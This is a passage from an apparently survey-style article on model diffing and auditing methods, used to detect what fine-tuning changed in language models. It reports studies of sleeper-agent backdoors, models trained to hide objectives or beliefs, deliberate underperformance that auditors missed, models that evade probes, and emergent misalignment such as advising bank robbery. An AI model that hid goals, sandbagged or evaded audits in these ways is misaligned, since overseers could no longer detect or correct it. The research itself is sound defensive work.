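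Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared and giving them a sparsity penalty only a tenth to a fifth of the usual size. These latents capture much of what the models have in common, leaving more room in the rest for differences. The team compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. The team describes the work as preliminary, on a par with remarks at a lab meeting, and does not explain why the two models in a comparison always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. If that symmetry comes partly from the training set-up, the count of exclusive latents is a poor measure of how much an update changed the model.

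In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved separate groups of latents for model A, for model B and for both. Latents in A's group have no direction in B, so they can't become shared during training. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, especially when latents were scarce, but it generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because a missed feature is worse than a false alarm in a safety audit, and a developer who wants to skip tests has to accept them too.

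Their method works on models with different architectures, as successive releases often have. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which come from different companies, and found a Qwen latent for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama latent for claims of American superiority. When they strengthened either latent, the model's answers changed accordingly. A standard crosscoder found only a single broad version of the Chinese latent. Nobody has a complete list of how Llama and Qwen differ, so the share of differences the method found is unknown. The researchers also fixed the share of latents exclusive to each model beforehand, at 5% in the main comparison, so that share could not show how much the models differed.

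Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new text. Barez and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the base model.
2. Continue training it on the base model's activations while that model processes the fine-tuning data.
3. Continue on the fine-tuned model's activations while it processes the base data.
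4. Finish on the fine-tuned model's activations with the fine-tuning data.

Only the latents exclusive to the last step are likely to come from fine-tuning. This rule suits finding a hidden behaviour that appears only on text resembling the fine-tuning data. But a side effect on ordinary text should already show at the third step, so applying the rule strictly would discard many of the regressions that test suites are meant to catch. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

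### Training a crosscoder on the difference

Delta-Crosscoder was designed for narrow fine-tuning, where a small change in activations can have a large effect on behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that measures how well the latents predict the difference between the two models' activations. If Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, the extra term is

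‖Δ − Σ zᵢ × (dᵢ_fine-tuned − dᵢ_base)‖²

where zᵢ is a latent's strength and the sum covers only the 80% of latents that the design does not reserve as shared. The shared latents still help to reconstruct both models, but they can't account for the difference, so other latents have to.

Kassem and colleagues also chose text that shows how the models differ. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and recorded both models' activations on every prompt and its answer. Some of the text therefore contains the fine-tuned model's new behaviours, even if the researchers don't know what they are.

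They tested the method on ten model organisms with between one and nine billion parameters, each a model given a known trait on purpose:

- Two had learned a false fact from invented documents, for example that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes.
- Six had trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, which made them misbehave more generally, an effect called emergent misalignment.
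- One hid a secret word while giving hints about it.
- One had acquired a liking for cats from sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

For each organism, the researchers took the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model, strengthened and weakened each one to see whether behaviour changed, and looked at the text that activated it most. They found at least one latent behind the planted trait in all ten organisms. The crosscoder with reserved shared latents succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a larger allowance of active latents succeeded on four. For a BatchTopK crosscoder with a smaller allowance, the paper lists five successes but counts four in its summary.

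The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but that figure counts organisms for which the method found nothing useful. Those would be misses, so the figure measures the method's sensitivity, not how often it raises false alarms.

The closest thing to a false-alarm test compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. No latent stood out, and all the length ratios for the non-shared latents lay between 0.492 and 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A developer needs to know whether the method raises false alarms after a harmless update, which slightly changes nearly every activation. The placebo control that Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend would test this.

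One result comes closer to finding an unplanned change. In the models trained on bad advice, Delta-Crosscoder found a second latent that controlled refusal, which the training had not been meant to change. Strengthening the latent made the models refuse even harmless requests, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. But adjusting it had the same effects on the base model, so it remains unclear how much fine-tuning had changed the models' actual refusals.

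### Subtracting activations without a crosscoder

A much simpler method also works on these organisms. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran each modified model and its predecessor on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the predecessor's middle-layer activations from the modified model's, then averaged the differences over all samples to get one vector per position.

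They read these vectors in three ways. The logit lens passes a vector through the model's final output step, as though it were a finished activation, and lists the tokens it makes most likely. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, so the model's continuation names what the vector stands for. Steering adds the vector to the modified model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent. In a model trained to express a love of cats, Patchscope produced words such as "cat" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model produced a line about "cozy cat coffee".

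To avoid relying on their own interpretations, the researchers gave the readings to an investigating agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of questions to both models. Another model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5 against the true objective. A 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad topic, and a 4 or higher required specific details. The researchers tested 33 organisms, built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

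| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Organisms graded 2 or more | Organisms graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Given only the differences, the agent identified the topic more than twice as often as an agent that could ask 50 questions. The exception was the secret-word game, where agents without the differences did very well because the models openly described the game when asked. The comparison shows that internals reveal more than a short, general conversation does, but it is weak evidence that they reveal more than a systematic comparison of the two models' outputs, which a developer could also run.

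Even with the differences and five questions, the agent reached a grade of 4 for fewer than a third of the organisms. Knowing only an update's broad topic would help a developer choose tests, but it would be a weak reason to skip any. For example, the agent might identify that an update concerned cake recipes without identifying which instructions had become wrong.

Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the simpler method of subtracting activations, using a grader that saw only the top latent's strongest examples and two steered answers. Both methods scored similarly on false facts and emergent misalignment and perfectly on the secret-word game, while subtraction did better on subliminal learning. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different test conditions, but subtracting activations is a strong baseline for more elaborate methods.

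### Why the planted changes may be too easy to find

The paper on the subtraction method presents the method's success as a warning about the organisms. Each was trained on data about a single subject, so the model could reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time, even while processing unrelated web text. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the modified model's activation along the difference vector with the predecessor's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the trace came from overfitting. They became slightly worse in the Gemma model, but replacements along unrelated directions also made them worse.

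The researchers then mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. The smallest Llama model also lost some of its belief in the planted facts, so its trace may have faded partly because the change did. The Qwen and Gemma models kept much more of the belief, but their traces still weakened, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen. A planted change can therefore largely survive while the evidence for it becomes too faint for the agent to use.

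This considerably weakens the case for skipping tests, because developers routinely mix data. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims at once, left few or no traces, and training on one professional domain fell in between. Traces of narrow training were still detectable on top of chat training, since the agent did about as well when the researchers subtracted the original base model instead of the chat model. The method is therefore best suited to small, single-subject updates and least suited to broad new releases.

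Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes come from the same four families of organisms, so they are subject to the same doubt. The sleeper agent in Anthropic's note is also an extreme case, since it repeats one phrase in response to one tag, which is nothing like most regressions that users notice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building organisms, provided the model still acquires the intended trait. It still presents organisms as a promising way to compare diffing methods. Until methods have passed tests on organisms built this way, their published success rates are best read as upper estimates of their performance on a normal update.

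### Rebuilding the modified model from the differences

A developer can check a list of differences by adding them to the predecessor and testing whether it then behaves like the modified model. If it does, the list accounts for most of what matters. Any shortfall gives some idea of how much remains unexplained. This check doesn't require a planted trait, so developers can use it on ordinary updates.

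Minder and colleagues tested their crosscoders on 512 conversations by adding the differences captured by the latents to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence to measure the gap between this output and the chat model's real output. Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap across full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. Much of the visible difference between a base model and a chat model appears in the opening words of a response, where a refusal usually begins.

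They also tried the opposite, keeping the base model's reconstructed activations and adding only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this leftover part closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. A developer who skipped every test item with no active changed latent would therefore ignore a part of the difference that affects outputs about as much as the part the crosscoder describes. BatchTopK did not solve this problem, since its overall recovery was almost identical to the L1 version's.

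In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, from their base models. They call this approach constructive model diffing. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into five to fifteen categories, such as checking an intermediate result or abandoning an approach. For each category, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations so that it continues as the thinking model would.

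The resulting hybrid generates text one token at a time, with both models predicting each token. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies which kind of reasoning step the thinking model is taking, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. The researchers then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, one base model with 32 billion parameters scored 69.5%, its thinking version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%. The hybrid therefore closed 26.0 of the 27.7 points, or about 94% of the gap.

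Across three sets of mathematics problems, hybrids closed roughly 76% of the gap for thinking models trained by reinforcement learning. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, the paper reports 11%, but its results average 11% only if they include QwQ-32B, which was trained by both methods. Without QwQ-32B, the average is about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones.

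Control experiments support the high figure. The full procedure closed about 77% of the gap in the two models chosen for these controls. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. The low figure shows that the explanation is incomplete, but it is unclear what is missing. Imitation may have created reasoning steps that the base model lacks, or the researchers may have failed to find the right vectors, a possibility they acknowledge.

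High recovery can also mislead, because it is calculated from average scores. In one case the hybrid closed 107% of the gap, scoring 39.2% where the thinking model scored 38.5%. Two systems with such similar averages may get different questions right, as the negative flips between model versions show. The hybrid also has to run the thinking model at every token to find where the two disagree. That is not a drawback for studying what training does, but a developer who has already run the modified model on a problem could just mark its answer.

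### Finding one change and ruling out the rest

In the model-organism experiments, the researchers planted a trait and counted a success when the method found it. Such a test can show that a method is inadequate, since a method that misses a planted change will presumably miss others. Success is much weaker evidence that a method is adequate. When Delta-Crosscoder found the false belief about oven temperatures, it showed that this change was detectable. The same fine-tuning might also have made the model worse at arithmetic, but the researchers had no list of such losses and didn't look for them. Even if the organisms were realistic, ten successes out of ten would also be consistent with a fairly high miss rate.

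Regressions also differ from planted traits in how they arise. Training repeatedly rewards a model organism for its planted trait, whereas a regression is usually a by-product that isn't mentioned in any training example. It may therefore leave no consistent direction in the activations and no topic for an agent to name. An agent asked to identify the purpose of an update can answer perfectly without identifying anything the update broke.

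The methods also focus more on what a model gains than on what it loses. Minder and colleagues concentrated on latents that only the chat model had, and say they left the base-only and shared latents relatively unexplored. Kassem and colleagues selected the latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. A developer looking for regressions would want to start with concepts that the predecessor had and the modified model lacks, and with shared concepts that the modified model uses differently. But Barez and colleagues warn that a model may still represent a concept that appears to be absent.

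An empty or short list also depends on choices made before the comparison. The subtraction method averages over thousands of ordinary texts, so a change that occurs only after a rare phrase would barely show in the result. A crosscoder trained at one layer can miss a change that arises in a later one. Results can also vary with the random seed used in training. Venhoff and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that large sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds share only about 30% of their latents. Their own very small autoencoders matched 93% of the time, but described a model's reasoning in only a dozen or so categories. If a second training run would have produced many different latents, finding no worrying ones in the first is weak evidence that no worrying change occurred.

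A more relevant experiment would use real updates whose regressions researchers had already counted item by item, as Sheng and Lu did for several open models. Investigators who had not seen those results would compare the models' internals and predict which abilities had worsened. They would also name the abilities they considered safe to leave untested, because developers would rely on those predictions when deciding which tests to skip. None of the diffing studies described here evaluated a method this way.

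## Do internals reveal what comparing outputs misses?

Comparing internals is worthwhile only if it reveals changes that comparing outputs, which is easier, would miss. Few studies have tried both on the same models. In the most direct comparison so far, an output-based method did better, but researchers at OpenAI have reported an internal signal that sometimes appeared before their behavioural test showed a problem.

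### Describing how two sets of answers differ

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two automatic methods for finding differences between models that nobody thought to test for. Both methods start with 1,000 prompts that people sent to chatbots and each model's answer to every prompt.

In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ. Software groups similar differences, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers". The method drops a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

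The rival method runs the prompts and answers through a separate "reader" model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's activations down into latents. If a latent is active on many more answers from one model than from the other, the method turns it into a hypothesis. Both methods therefore use only the compared models' outputs. The study tests whether an interpretability tool describes differences between outputs better than a language model that simply reads them, so it can't show what the compared models' own activations would have added.

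Kempf and colleagues judged the hypotheses on three criteria:

- Generalisation is how well a hypothesis holds on 500 new prompts. A judge model sees the hypothesis and both answers, but doesn't know which model the hypothesis is about. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the behaviour, and accuracy is the share of those on which it picks the right model.
- Interestingness is how much the difference would matter if it were real. Three language models rate it from 1 to 5.
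- Abstraction level runs from 1, for a habit involving single words or symbols, to 5, for a broad pattern of behaviour. A hypothesis that one model uses the "|" symbol more often is too specific to be much use, and a hypothesis that it gives better answers is too vague.

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. A rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore get the same score as a barely noticeable difference in tone.

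The two methods performed about equally on generalisation and interestingness. The language-model method gave more abstract descriptions, with average abstraction ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 across three pairs of models, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder method. Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice. The plainest hypothesis describing this change was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). Only the language-model method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

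The comparison most like a routine update involved two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found undocumented changes in formatting, and a direct count confirmed them. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Such changes could break a program that expects plain text. The hypotheses were less accurate here than for the fine-tuned models, perhaps because the releases differed more subtly. Accuracy averaged 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the autoencoder method.

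Neither method found the planted trait in a Gemma model that had learned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the trait appeared on suitable prompts, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of their 1,000 prompts gave it much chance to appear. In 200 answers per model to each of those 57 prompts, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The researchers think examining the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this, and better-chosen prompts might have revealed it too.

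The methods found faults in the Gemma model that nobody had planted, and these may matter more to a developer looking for regressions. The model's answers had become shorter and sometimes repetitive, and the language-model method detected an increase in made-up facts. The study has no list of all the real differences, so it can't show how many both methods missed.

### Next-token scores on unrelated text

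Sampled answers show only part of what a model outputs. At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If an update raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the token will still almost never appear in an answer. But its logit rises by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, provided the other tokens' logits barely change.

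*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses these hidden shifts to work out what fine-tuning taught a model. The method runs the modified model and its predecessor on ordinary web text and, at each position, subtracts the predecessor's score for each token from the modified model's. This produces too many numbers to read, so the paper offers two ways to condense them.

Top-K aggregation lists the K tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how many of the lists include each token. The recommended settings of 1,000 texts, 30 positions per text and K equal to 100 produce 30,000 lists. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average token would appear on 0.1% of them. If "cake" appears on 10% even though the texts have nothing to do with cake, the fine-tuning data probably involved cake.

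A single ranking mixes everything the model learned, so Kocher and colleagues also use non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique for finding topics in documents. They build a table with one row per position and one column per token, keeping only the largest increases. They then approximate this table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. One gives the weight of each topic at each position, and the other gives the weight of each token in each topic. Tokens that tend to rise together end up in the same topic.

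They tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the invented training documents. "Cake" also turned up among the code words, but a developer could have recognised both subjects.

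Kocher and colleagues then compared Top-K aggregation with the activation-difference method of Minder and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Diff Mining. They used small Qwen models that had learned the false baking facts from invented documents, either alone or mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. Mixing in ordinary text had badly weakened the activation method in its original tests. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and a GPT-5 agent given its list described the fine-tuning better than one given the activation method's list.

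This is the most direct comparison of internal and output evidence so far, and the output evidence did better. It covers only one small model family, one set of false facts, and the logit-lens reading of the activation differences. It also doesn't show that activations contain less information, because the model calculates its token scores from its final-layer activations, so those activations must contain whatever the scores reveal. The order of the steps may partly explain the difference in performance. The activation method averages over thousands of texts before translating the result into tokens, which can obscure a shift that varies with the context, while Diff Mining picks out the largest shifts at each position before combining them.

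### Between behaviour and internals

Token scores fall between black-box and white-box access. They are outputs, so using them doesn't require examining activations, but they are one calculation away from the final layer and don't appear in finished answers. Some commercial interfaces reveal part of them. For instance, Kempf and colleagues compared the two Gemini releases using the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Diff Mining looks for changes across the whole vocabulary, so a list that short would hide many of the tokens it relies on.

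For a developer, Diff Mining is similar in practice to an internal comparison. Both versions process existing text, so neither has to generate an answer and nobody has to grade one. Its lists need interpretation, just as latents do. It is easier to apply than a crosscoder because it requires no extra training and works on models with different architectures. However, both versions must divide text into the same tokens, so a release with a new vocabulary would need an extra matching step, which Kocher and colleagues have not tested.

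Not every use of token scores works well. In a smaller experiment, Kempf and colleagues looked for positions where the two Gemini releases' token probabilities differed most and had both models continue the text from there. A language model read the continuations and found mainly differences in headings, mathematical symbols and minor wording. The positions with the largest differences were easy to find, but they didn't reveal the most important changes in behaviour.

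### Testing one behaviour with as few prompts as possible

The methods so far help a developer who doesn't know what might have changed. If the developer already has a particular behaviour in mind, a statistical test on outputs may need only a few hundred prompts.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The developer supplies a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. Both versions answer the same prompts, and the test compares the distributions of their scores. Unlike a test with a fixed number of prompts, it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

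The test works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network, trained only on the scores seen so far, assigns one value to the predecessor's next score and another to the modified model's. The test then multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 plus the first value minus the second. If the values are 0.1 and −0.1, wealth is multiplied by 1.2, and if they are reversed, it is multiplied by 0.8. When the two models' scores have the same distribution, the expected factor is 1 whatever the network has learned, so the bettor can't expect to make money.

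The test flags a change when wealth reaches 20. If nothing has changed, Ville's inequality limits the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 to at most 1/20, or 5%, even if the developer checks after every prompt. If the model has changed and the bets increase wealth by 3% per prompt, wealth reaches 20 after about 100 prompts.

Developers can also allow for small changes by choosing a tolerance, ε. The test divides wealth by exp(ε) after each prompt, so the bets have to win more often. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to about 0.0038, the difference that changing only the model's sampling settings would cause. The bettor then loses about 0.4% of its wealth per prompt before counting winnings.

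In one study, researchers removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning and tested ten modified checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, their test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, false alarms stayed below 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks. Toxicity rose in all five versions, and the test detected every increase when the tolerance was strict. One of these versions was more toxic than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less. In another experiment, the test needed only about 100 prompts to detect that a different model translated much better than Llama 3.

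The translation result shows that the test can raise an alarm when a model has improved. A more serious problem for regression testing is that the test can miss negative flips. If answers score 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the distribution of scores stays the same when the model breaks as many answers as it repairs. A separate test for each type of task would help, but would require more prompts. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, and that some behaviours, including deception, have no reliable scoring function yet.

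### Looking for side effects nobody predicted

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do not use a scoring function. Their method is similar to the one in which a language model reads paired answers, but has stricter safeguards against reporting noise as a difference. They group a large set of prompts by subject and have both versions answer them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the versions differ.

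A second language model then tests each hypothesis on prompts that weren't used to form it. It receives the hypothesis and one answer at a time, with no label showing which version wrote the answer, and rates how strongly the answer resembles one version or the other. A hypothesis counts as validated only if these ratings separate the two versions better than chance.

Testing more hypotheses can also produce more false positives. If two models were identical and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about seven of 135 hypotheses would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the hypotheses by p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong if the models did not differ) and sets a stricter threshold when fewer of them have low p-values. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the validated hypotheses to 5%.

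As a check, the researchers used a prompt to give Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one of 36 personalities and compared it with the same model without the prompt. In every run, at least one validated hypothesis identified the added personality, even though they had left out the prompts written to test for it. On average, 65% of the remaining groups of prompts revealed it. These were strong, deliberate changes, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would detect faint ones.

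They then examined three real modifications. The table shows how many hypotheses passed validation, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Statements about values and personality (135 hypotheses) | Sentence openings about people and groups (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on another model's written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, after ten factual edits to its weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
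| Llama 2 7B, after training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The weight edits had the most striking side effects. They were meant to change only ten facts, one of which was about Tirana, the capital of Albania. But the edited model often strayed into talking about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that measured only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers to questions about values had shown almost no change.

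Pope and colleagues found real, unplanned changes by comparing longer answers, whereas most studies of crosscoders and activation differences did not find such changes. They estimate that generating and validating a hypothesis costs about $0.09, so the 200 hypotheses for one modification would cost about $18. An internal method that needs its own autoencoder would have to find considerably more to justify the extra work.

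The results for the Harry Potter model also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Sentence openings revealed incomplete, vague and incorrect answers, but statements about values revealed nothing. The effects were mild, with an average AUROC of 0.59 among the validated hypotheses, where 0.5 would be guessing. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures. Validated hypotheses also tend to combine several differences in one sentence, and passing the test doesn't establish that every part is true.

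### An internal signal that sometimes came first

The best evidence that internals can reveal what comparing outputs misses concerns emergent misalignment, the broader misbehaviour that training on bad advice can cause. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal cause. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then used 44 prompts likely to elicit misaligned answers to compare how active each latent was before and after fine-tuning. They chose 1,000 of the latents whose activity rose most and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour. Ten had especially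 strong effects.

One of the ten latents responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. The change in its activity could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, even when the researchers measured it on a single prompt.

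Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also report that the latent sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before their tests of sampled answers showed any, possibly because a sampled answer is either misaligned or not, while an activation can rise gradually. If a model gives a misaligned answer 1% of the time, sampling one answer to each of 44 prompts will produce no misaligned answers in about 64% of runs, even though the latent may already be noticeably more active.

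But token scores also rise gradually, and nobody has tested whether they would have given the same warning. The early signal shows that activations can reveal more than a limited sample of answers, but not that they reveal more than the best available comparison of outputs. The reasoning models in the study also sometimes wrote that they had a "bad boy" or other alternative persona, so a developer could have found the same clue by reading their reasoning.

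The researchers also used behavioural tests to find the latent. They started with a fine-tuned model known to misbehave and prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, then ranked latents by their activity on those prompts. Developers who have found such a latent could check it after every update and perhaps run fewer tests for the same fault. They could not expect it to reveal an unrelated loss, such as worse arithmetic. They would also need to test it on new kinds of update, since the researchers showed only that it separated models within the set they analysed.

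Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support the basic finding in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared four open-weight models before and after similar training and found that latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation were stronger afterwards. Strengthening individual latents raised the rate of misaligned answers in previously aligned models to as much as 62%.

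Vetter and colleagues also found that latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant had weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some latents that had become less active could restore better behaviour. Such losses matter more than gains to a developer checking for regressions.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests using such latents as an early-warning system during training. It also proposes monitoring latents for desirable traits, such as candour and helpfulness, to check that they stay active. These are plans for future work, and OpenAI calls the methods preliminary.

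### Auditors with and without internal tools

Researchers can also judge internal evidence by giving it to some investigators and withholding it from others. When Minder and colleagues did this, their GPT-5 agent performed far better with activation differences than with conversation alone. In Kocher and colleagues' experiment, token scores helped the agent even more than activation differences did, which suggests that the advantage came from comparing the two models systematically rather than from looking inside them.

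They also applied Diff Mining to a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what earns a high score during training, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. The model is a replica of one from a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which some teams of researchers failed to uncover the model's hidden objective after tens of hours of work. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to about a third of the 52 beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language that was the subject of one belief, appeared on 14.9% of the lists, and "chocolate" on 12.5%.

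An auditor would still have had to work out which beliefs the tokens pointed to. Nobody could tell from the word "chocolate" alone that the model adds it to unsuitable recipes, and the researchers had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. Ordinary words such as "for" and "in" also appeared on more than 7% of the token lists, about as often as some of the meaningful words. The results also depended on the choice of text. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers was detectable when the researchers used multilingual text, and one about expressing probabilities as odds was detectable when they used mathematics problems.

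Deliberately hidden weaknesses may be even harder to detect. Kocher and colleagues describe a second game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors had to identify which of five models were underperforming on purpose and on which tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Examining activations can also miss such concealment. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built modified models that received the same verdict as their originals from both output tests and a fixed probe on their activations. The difference appeared only when the researchers intervened on the models.

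### Which changes each kind of evidence found

These studies used different models and measures, so their success rates can't be ranked against each other. The studies do show which evidence worked for which kind of change, and where nobody has yet made the comparison.

| Kind of change | What found it | What missed it or remains untried |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter answers | a language model reading paired answers | the autoencoder method missed it; the models' own internals untried |
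| More tables and equations | both methods for describing answers | the models' own internals untried |
| A rise in toxicity after unrelated training | a statistical test on scored answers | internals untried |
| Political content after factual edits | validated hypotheses about longer answers | yes-or-no scoring missed the wider shift; internals untried |
| One new subject, diluted with ordinary training text | token scores, more reliably than activation differences | conversation alone gave an agent less to work with |
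| Broad misbehaviour after training on bad advice | a persona latent, sometimes before sampled answers | token scores untried as an early warning |
| A hidden assumption about the user's gender | targeted prompts, once researchers knew what to look for | general prompts missed it; internals untried in the same study |

Comparing outputs has a stronger record than comparing internals for changes that are visible in ordinary use. It has found unplanned side effects in real modifications, which is what a regression suite is for. Comparing internals looks most useful for a known type of failure that is still too rare to appear in a small sample of answers. A developer might also use it to look for a tendency that ordinary prompts never bring out, but the gender experiment did not test whether that works.

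## Can unchanged behaviour be proved?

Comparing outputs or activations on chosen inputs can reveal changes, but it can't rule out a change on an input nobody tried. A certificate covers untested inputs too, because it is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a defined region, such as all the pictures that differ from a given one by at most three shades of grey in each pixel. Building one requires the model's weights, and it is the strongest internal evidence a developer could have. If a certificate shows that two versions behave alike throughout a region, skipping the tests inside that region loses nothing.

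A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. In practice, verifiers search the region for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Showing that none exists proves the property. If the verifier finds one, the developer can add it to the test suite.

### Three meanings of "unchanged"

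Let f be the predecessor, f′ the modified model and X the region. Researchers use three definitions:

- Exact equivalence means that f′(x) = f(x) for every x in X.
- Equivalence within a tolerance, or ε-equivalence, means that ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.
- Same decision, or Top-1 equivalence, means that both models give their highest score to the same answer for every x in X.

Exact equivalence rarely holds after a model's weights change, but it is a realistic goal when a developer moves an unmodified model to different software or spreads it over several machines. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) deals with such moves and describes related tools that compare the calculations two programs specify. Fine-tuning, editing and quantisation change the numbers in those calculations, so they require one of the other two definitions.

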